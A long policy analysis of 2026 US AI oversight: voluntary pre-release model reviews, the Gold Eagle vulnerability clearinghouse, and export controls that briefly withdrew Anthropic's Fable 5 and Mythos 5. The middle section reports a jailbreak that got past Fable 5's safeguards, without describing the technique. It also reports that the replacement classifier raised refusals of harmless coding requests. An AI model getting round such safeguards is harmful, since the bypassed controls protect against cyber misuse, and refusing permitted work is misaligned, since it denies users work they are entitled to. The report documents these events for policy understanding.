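The order also provides for developers and the government to choose the trusted partners together, which is not how Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's first members. But the order contains no procedure for resolving disagreements, and this part of it gives officials no power to overrule a developer if they object to a partner.

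Section 3(c) rules out using the review provisions to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, so the order could not be used to carry out Hassett's idea. But the clause only limits how officials may interpret that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the administration could still use its powers under other laws, as it did later in June when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models.

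### The unpublished framework

CBS News reported that the White House had finalised the voluntary framework by the beginning of August. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but they had no plans to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

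Most public information about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed by companies or officials. According to those cited in Axios' *Scoop*, a covered frontier model must be closed (its developer does not release it for others to download), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework reportedly does not clearly define the last two terms, so a company with the second- or third-best model would have trouble working out whether the framework applied to it.

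The same sources said that during the government's 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to public release instead of early versions. Reviewing a late version has an advantage because a developer may change an early one considerably before selling it, but it also leaves less time to fix serious problems, particularly if the company has already announced a launch date.

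The framework's clearest gap is its exclusion of open models. It reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so testing by officials would make little difference unless it happened before release. Kimi K3, the open-weight model that AISI and CAISI tested, would fall outside the framework however well it performed. It did worse in that test than the best closed models had, so the gap may matter less now than it will when open models catch up.

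The order requires secrecy only for the test. Officials have good reasons to keep the test classified, since a published list of dangerous tasks might help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass. But the White House could publish the definitions, the deadlines and the rules for choosing partners without revealing any test questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House urging it to release the framework, but the White House had not done so by 10 September.

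### Which models the government has reviewed

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, so there is no reliable public list of reviewed models.

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in early September that the administration had reviewed the model before release. He stressed that the company had not been obliged to take part, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He also called the process productive. He didn't say what officials found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result, so his account isn't enough to judge whether such reviews work.

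Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber that same month. These cases look similar to the reviews the order describes, but they came before the August framework, so they can't be evidence that it changed anything.

By late September, officials seemed to regard reviews as routine. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with Britain's AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official reportedly said that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". If so, officials have tested more models than the companies have acknowledged. It is unclear from the remark whether those tests took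 place under the new framework or the older agreements with CAISI.

### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

The clearinghouse deals with duplicated searches and reports, a problem that the models had already made worse. If three banks each use an AI model to search the same open-source program and find the same flaw, each has paid for the same search, and the program's volunteer maintainers must read, test and compare three reports before they can start on a patch.

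Open-source projects were receiving far more security reports. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that its private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, said its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Both examples come from Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, which also found that many of the newer reports described real flaws. Maintainers therefore could no longer solve the problem by discarding bad reports.

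The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, and named it Gold Eagle. A senior official told reporters that it would prevent duplicate scanning, confirm that reported flaws were real, and bring together government and industry engineers to decide which to fix first. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House would not name the companies involved.

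According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection is particularly important because a collection of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to an attacker, a risk the Congressional Research Service had warned about a few days earlier.

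In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a working part of the system. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the software collects vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. A report that meets CISA's standards then becomes a case in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate disclosure between researchers and software makers. In the example of the three banks, the maintainers should get one confirmed case instead of three unchecked messages.

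Gold Eagle has a practical use, but there is little evidence about how well it works. The White House claimed at the July launch that it had already begun collecting vulnerabilities from several industries and helping to distribute patches, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. There seem to be no public figures on how many flaws it has received, how many duplicates it has removed, or how many patches resulted. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown, but expected the programme to help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first.

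Even if the software works well, Gold Eagle could have limited effect because it coordinates repairs but cannot order companies to make them. Companies may also hesitate to report what they find. In July, a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reports vulnerabilities could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). In early September, Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a briefing for companies, still listed liability and confidentiality among the issues to consider before taking part. If a bank stays out to limit its legal risk, other users of the same software miss the warning it could have given.

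CISA's capacity is another concern. The agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the Trump administration began, and in the spring the administration proposed cutting the agency's programmes by $700 million, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Software can remove duplicate reports, but experienced staff still have to negotiate with a supplier that disputes a flaw or can't fix it quickly.

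Installing patches can also disrupt systems. In November, a communications system inside the NSA had an outage that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked to patching a flaw found with heavy help from AI. Several large outages occurred elsewhere around the same time, but Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase attributed theirs to unrelated causes. If the NSA struggles to install an urgent patch, a small utility with one IT employee will probably find it harder. Finding flaws faster therefore helps less than the White House's launch claims suggested, unless organisations also get help installing patches.

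The departments behind Gold Eagle have had security problems of their own. In late November, attackers gained access to some systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau that holds sensitive financial records. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* also reported recent breaches at the CIA and the FBI. The Treasury had not disclosed how the attackers got in, so it is unclear whether they used AI or whether Gold Eagle could have helped. Trump had also just replaced the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, whose office had a part in almost every major task in the June order. His successor, Kirsten Davies, previously led cybersecurity at Unilever.

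### How much did the order change?

CSIS doubted that the order would change how developers dealt with the government, because the model-sharing provisions were voluntary and most major developers had already agreed to testing by CAISI. On this reading, the order mostly extended an existing industry practice to more federal agencies.

CSIS also worried about who was in charge. It noted that the Treasury would lead the clearinghouse while agencies with more cybersecurity expertise acted as consultants, and that the White House chief of staff had a role in the provisions on covered models. The second concern seems somewhat overstated because, under the text, agencies consult the chief of staff when they design the process, but the NSA director makes each designation.

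The order's defenders rate it more highly. Bessent told senators that it struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety". A Congressional Research Service briefing does not endorse the order, but it gives some support to the view that the order was a substantial step. It argues that by creating a category of covered models, the government began to treat advanced AI as a dual-use technology that calls for early oversight, as it already does with some sensors and lasers. A review might catch dangerous capabilities sooner, but the briefing says this could fail if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of covered models was too narrow, or the review was too short.

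CSIS is right about the companies' legal position, since the order did not oblige them to do anything, but it is less accurate about practice. The order gave the NSA a formal role in judging commercial models, provided for government access before trusted partners got a model, gave officials a part in choosing those partners, and led to a clearinghouse that now processes reports. The CAISI agreements, as CSIS and the Congressional Research Service describe them, included none of these.

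After the administration used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models off the market, other developers also had reason to think that refusing a voluntary review could harm their business. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine how that episode affected companies' compliance. No developer has said publicly that it took part for this reason, but it would help explain why Altman said OpenAI had "of course" submitted Astra. If so, much of the pressure on developers comes from export control powers that are separate from the order, and developers cannot easily predict when the government will use them.

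The administration has stayed with voluntary commitments since then. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on internal controls and audits that Trump called "self-policing". A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the accord as a move away from the government scrutiny that the June order had promised. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a first board-level compliance review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

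A legal duty to report incidents is still possible. In October Trump put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the possible downsides of regulating it too heavily. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter reportedly covers whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

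## What happened when the US government cut off access itself?

Ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so on 12 June 2026 it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

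### From launch to shutdown

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic objected to possible uses in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and was fighting the label in court (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

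Around the start of June the administration also threatened Anthropic with export controls. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the White House said it had learned that a foreign organisation with access to Mythos had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without needing the threat.

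Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later claimed that officials had explicitly approved the release.

On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that users could jailbreak the models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and belonged to Glasswing, but it also competes with the company. It is unclear whether Amazon volunteered the warning. Nolan reports that a source told Politico the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model, while Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on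 security risks. At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much chance Anthropic had to respond. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, also phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him to expect a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m.

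The ban in the letter covered only foreign nationals, but that included people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Amodei realised he would have to take the models offline for everyone, and called Lutnick back that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. If that is accurate, the administration used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans too. Users lost access to Fable at about 10 p.m.

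Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. But many businesses reach a model through other software, such as a sales platform or programming tool that sends it requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to look for such connections and work out which foreign staff could use them, even indirectly.

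### How serious was the jailbreak?

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagree about how dangerous that was and how Anthropic reacted.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar who now helps lead Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's version on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks's claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the government had imposed the export control reluctantly and that he hoped Fable could return soon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem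 or paused access instead of dismissing the issue.

Officials may also have worried that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor reported that the government suspected this, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company, according to Nolan.

Anthropic answered the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen only a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. No tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic thought perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any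 developer, and warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later tested this claim on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. A foreign attacker could therefore have got this particular help elsewhere.

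These were Anthropic's own tests, but outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, gave the most detailed assessment. She had read Amazon's report and found that it described ordinary defensive work. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that nobody could remove the ability in question without making the model worse at fixing software, and that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable within months.

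Anthropic had sent Moussouris the report, so she wasn't entirely neutral. But she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose decision she was criticising. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, by her account, her colleagues had not read the report.

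Officials say they did not rely only on Amazon's warning. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The letter reached Anthropic less than a day after Jassy's warning, so any tests officials ran before sending it must have been quick.

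The available evidence favours Anthropic on the danger. Sacks's phrase about a cyber weapon is hard to reconcile with a result that much weaker models could reproduce. The government has a better case about the safeguards, because they failed to block behaviour that Anthropic had designed them to block as a precaution. Officials had also spent two months hearing from Anthropic how dangerous Mythos-level models could be, so they understandably took a reported bypass seriously. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to act, but in its statement that evening the company plainly disagreed that the finding justified withdrawing the model.

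### How export law applies to an AI model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency Kessler runs, enforces controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. Its powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and detailed regulations.

BIS can move quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler told the committee that, unlike licence applications, these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a letter covering every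 foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

The letter covered people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer who is there on a work visa, the law treats the company as having exported the design to India. The rule doesn't count permanent residents of the United States as foreign. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the State Department and White House, said the Biden administration generally exempted its controls on emerging technologies from this rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

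It's much less clear that using a chatbot is an export. The best candidate for controlled technology is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But a customer who types a question into Fable gets only an answer, and the weights stay on the servers. A control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warned that those employees might include researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

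Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the government's reasoning more closely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that the ban did not match a regulation Commerce had partly relied on. The regulation concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the ban applied to citizens of every country. Commerce also did not explain what the military-intelligence use was. It separately cited a legal power to set interim controls on emerging technologies.

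The deemed-export rule applies only when technology is "released", and the essay gives reasons to doubt that letting someone use a model does this. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology was not enough, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could respond that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the regulations already exclude compiled programs from the rule, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from them, so it would be odd to treat distillation more strictly.

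Rozenshtein suggests Commerce could also argue that individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needed them to build a cyberweapon. That argument would apply better to a dangerous answer than to this letter, which required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it.

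Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible before the letter became public. The later essay, written once the text was available, called it "novel and uncertain". A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June, while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. According to a US official quoted by Axios, the engineers first tried to show they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more, and the heads of the agencies involved gradually approved them. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, went through the technical details with government specialists.

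On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which the company described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed off for several more days. This order follows the logic of restricted access, because Mythos went to approved organisations, while anyone could have signed up for Fable.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view is compatible with the US official's account only if CAISI thought the original safeguards were strong in general but inadequate against this technique.

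The new classifier made Fable more likely to refuse harmless requests during routine programming and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and she seems to have been at least partly right.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government when the controls ended:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and lend them technical staff for the tests.
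- It would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its fixes for testing, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear which of these, if any, the government demanded. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, but the company presented the list as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. It mentioned no penalty for breaking them. The company also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how severe a jailbreak is.

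The end of the controls did not leave Anthropic free to decide who could use Mythos 5. On 30 June the company was still coordinating with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could regain access. Several allied governments were alarmed that the foreign partners' access depended on that decision.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that access to Mythos 5 was partly restored. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and that officials then asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. About 20 customers got access, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

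Accounts differ on how much control officials had over that group. OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent a list. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported that officials approved access customer by customer. Quartz (2026) likewise calls the result a "government-curated access list" and notes that this went beyond the voluntary reviews in the June order.

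OpenAI cooperated because it saw the process as the quickest route to a wider release, but it objected in public, arguing that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The model became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

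Because officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation for the export controls. Some people suspected that the administration was simply punishing Anthropic, partly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. The White House denied any connection. But officials did treat the two companies differently, making a request of OpenAI before its launch and issuing Anthropic a legal order three days after its own. Some of that difference may come from timing, because by late June OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that released a model and left any dispute with the government until afterwards.

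### Was this "a de-facto licensing regime"?

A person familiar with the events told Axios in June that "this is a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. If that is right, the administration had in effect imposed the mandatory licensing that it disclaimed in its June order.

Officials said and did several things that looked like licensing. One official told Axios that any future model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler later told Congress that companies that avoided the voluntary route now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The CEPA think tank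 concluded that the controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight.

Other facts fit less well. Anthropic broke no rule by launching Fable 5 without a licence. Some officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" the June order, but the order gave agencies until August to design the review process, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow in June. OpenAI agreed to a request and got a general release within two weeks, so nobody learned whether the government could lawfully have stopped the release.

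The export power also has a gap that a real licensing law would not. The letter didn't forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, so a developer that could prove that all of a model's users were citizens or permanent residents could have kept it running. That would be impractical for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but much easier for a model like Mythos, whose users already go through identity checks. The same letter might therefore restrict the most dangerous models less than the ordinary ones.

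So the claim is right that developers were under pressure, but it overstates how organised the arrangement was. In the summer of 2026, a company with a model as capable as Mythos had good reason to think it needed the administration's consent. But it did not get what a licence normally provides, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and some assurance that the permission would last. If officials approved Fable before its launch, as Anthropic says, the approval held for only three days afterwards.

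Critics from both parties objected to the lack of rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access to new models. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called it "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports. Anthropic objected to the process, but accepts that the government should have the power to block unsafe models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for such a power, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism.

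Officials have kept the option open. In an October interview, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). He gave the June controls as his example and mentioned stopping foreign nationals from using particular software (SBS News, in Korean, *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*). He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

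Michael's condition was cooperation, which is much vaguer than a limit on what a model can do. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that his remarks could amount to jawboning, in which officials use threats to get agreements they then call voluntary. It warned that a president could use the same power against a company whose model he considered politically biased. It also claimed that companies have no way to challenge such decisions in court. That looks too strong, given the June lawsuit, but a company that has to switch off its main product can't easily wait for a judgment.

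On 4 November Michael said that "in the next week or two" the Super Intelligence Force would publish the laws and regulations that already apply to American AI developers. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he wanted to give the public confidence in the companies, and feared that Congress might otherwise pass a law that could "kill the industry". Developers could learn from the list which powers the government thinks it has, but they would still need to know what would lead officials to use them. Anthropic did not know this when it released Fable.

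## How do AI developers influence the rules?

The US government can force a developer to withdraw a model, as it did with Anthropic in June, but developers have several ways to influence the government. They know what a new model can do before officials do, and some of their executives can phone the president. Developers also publish policy plans, hire lobbyists, lend engineers to agencies and help write technical standards. However, they often disagree about what the rules should be, and some have lost important disputes.

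### Deciding what to announce, and when

When a developer discovers a dangerous ability in its own model, it chooses whom to tell first and how to describe the danger. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on the same day in April, so the public learned of the problem and Anthropic's answer, restricted access, at the same time. President Trump's executive order followed eight weeks later.

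The companies were more cooperative about the cryptographic weaknesses they found later in the year, reporting them to the government before telling the public. On 2 December, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and told agencies to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

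OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Apple and others then issued a joint public statement supporting the US government's call to upgrade encryption, and said they were helping organisations do so (Chan, 2026, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). The NSA had warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. An organisation that upgrades only once its encryption can be broken will therefore be too late to protect the data it has already sent.

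This is a poor example of companies shaping policy for their own benefit. The government already wanted the change, and nearly everyone who uses the internet would benefit from it. Some of the companies may sell more cloud services and software as customers upgrade, but the main reasons for upgrading have little to do with those sales.

Announcements can also have commercial value. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public when it reported a method that quantum computers could use to attack even post-quantum encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assesses research in the field, considered such threats largely hypothetical for now, according to CBS News. Defenders can use a report like Anthropic's as a warning, but investors can also use it to gauge how capable the company's models are, and few outsiders can quickly judge how serious the finding is.

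### Phoning the president

The clearest case of direct contact concerns the executive order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May. The White House reportedly showed a draft to private-sector representatives late on 19 May (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At least two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they favoured the order's voluntary reviews (Kahn, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, 2026).

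Three prominent people objected: David Sacks; Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models; and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Sacks had stepped down as White House AI czar in late March but still attended official briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. He then called Trump on the day of the ceremony. According to a Politico account that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and slow releases. He also worried that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

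Musk and Zuckerberg warned Trump that the reviews could slow AI development, according to The Decoder. Semafor reports that the lobbying succeeded because Musk and others could appeal to people in the vice president's office and the National Economic Council who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible. The council's director, Kevin Hassett, had suggested licensing models only a week earlier, so the White House was already divided before the calls.

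The effect of each call is harder to establish. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but Musk and Zuckerberg may have done so only after he had announced the delay. The evidence of influence is therefore strongest for Sacks, who was no longer a full-time official and did not run an AI company. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

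It is unclear what the objectors wanted beyond stopping the signing. A technology industry source asked why the Treasury should lead on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, a job that usually falls to CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The source also asked whether giving a model to the US government for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied countries for their own tests. The claim that companies asked for a 14-day review is unconfirmed, and Axios, Kahn and Semafor do not mention it.

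#### What the calls changed

Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. The Treasury kept its leading role despite that complaint. The main apparent concession was to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. CSIS thought this was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and others who sympathised with the industry.

The cut from 90 days to 30 may be smaller than it looks, because the two periods are counted back from different releases. Under the draft, as Axios described it, developers would share a model at least 90 days before its public release. The signed order's period is up to 30 days before the release to trusted partners. In the earlier example, a developer gives a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Officials would have had it by 2 September under the draft, and could have it from 1 September under the signed order.

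The difference is larger when the partner stage is short. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, so a 30-day review before it would have begun 43 days before the public release, less than half the 90 days in the draft. The wording may also have changed from a minimum ("at least" 90 days) to a maximum ("up to" 30 days), although Kahn describes the draft's period as "up to 90 days".

CSIS said the delay and the softer text supported the view that leading technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the executive branch. The delay supports this view, because a few conversations helped to cancel a ceremony that some guests were already travelling to. The softer text is weaker evidence, because officials were also arguing among themselves about whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should test models, and they may have used the extra days to settle other disagreements.

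### Publishing a plan

Developers also try to influence policy in public. OpenAI's April action plan was partly an argument against Anthropic's approach at the time. OpenAI argued that advanced cyber capabilities would almost certainly spread worldwide, so democratic countries should use their temporary lead to equip as many trusted defenders as possible, a strategy it called "controlled acceleration". It also asked the government to identify the sectors that most needed help, and to lead a coordination hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share threat information and respond quickly.

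OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer wide access, because every approved defender is a possible customer. In August it expanded a programme that puts its cyber models inside other companies' security products (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). A policy that limited such models to 50 organisations would have left little room for that business. OpenAI's argument for wide access may still be right, but its commercial interest is a reason to look for support from people who don't sell the models.

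On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI published a more ambitious plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposed that Congress require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. It could not block a release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

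The plan would also set a legal deadline for CAISI to finish testing a model. If the deadline were 60 days, for example, the developer could release its model on day 61 without penalty, even if CAISI's staff had been busy with other models and hadn't finished testing it. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but how well it protected the public would depend on how well Congress funded CAISI. OpenAI also asked for permanent legal status, more money, faster hiring and secure computers for the agency, which would make missed deadlines less likely.

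Other parts of the plan would put real burdens on large developers. They would have to:

- pay for a yearly independent audit
- report critical safety incidents
- protect unreleased models from theft
- protect employees who report serious risks.

OpenAI wanted enforceable penalties for companies that failed to meet these duties and opposed blanket protection from liability. It also proposed barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This ban could improve government security, but it would favour companies that already cooperate with American testers over many foreign developers and makers of open-weight models.

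#### From state laws to a federal one

OpenAI also seeks to shape national rules through state governments, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". States first develop similar laws, as OpenAI says California, New York and Illinois have done with SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Congress would then turn the common parts into a national law that overrides state laws on the same risks. Semafor reported in May that OpenAI was pushing for state rules and that the White House had privately approved, even though an earlier executive order had threatened states that passed unwelcome AI laws.

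A single national law would be simpler for companies that operate nationwide, and it could spare them from having to follow the strictest state's rules. But states could no longer respond if Congress wrote a weak law or was slow to update it. OpenAI would let states continue to regulate other matters, such as children's safety and the environmental effects of AI.

#### How Anthropic's position differs

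Anthropic was initially more cautious than OpenAI about access. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasted Anthropic's tighter control with OpenAI's plan. The companies disagree more about who should make the final decision on a release. OpenAI would leave it to the developer after a compulsory test, while Amodei wants the government to be able to block unsafe models.

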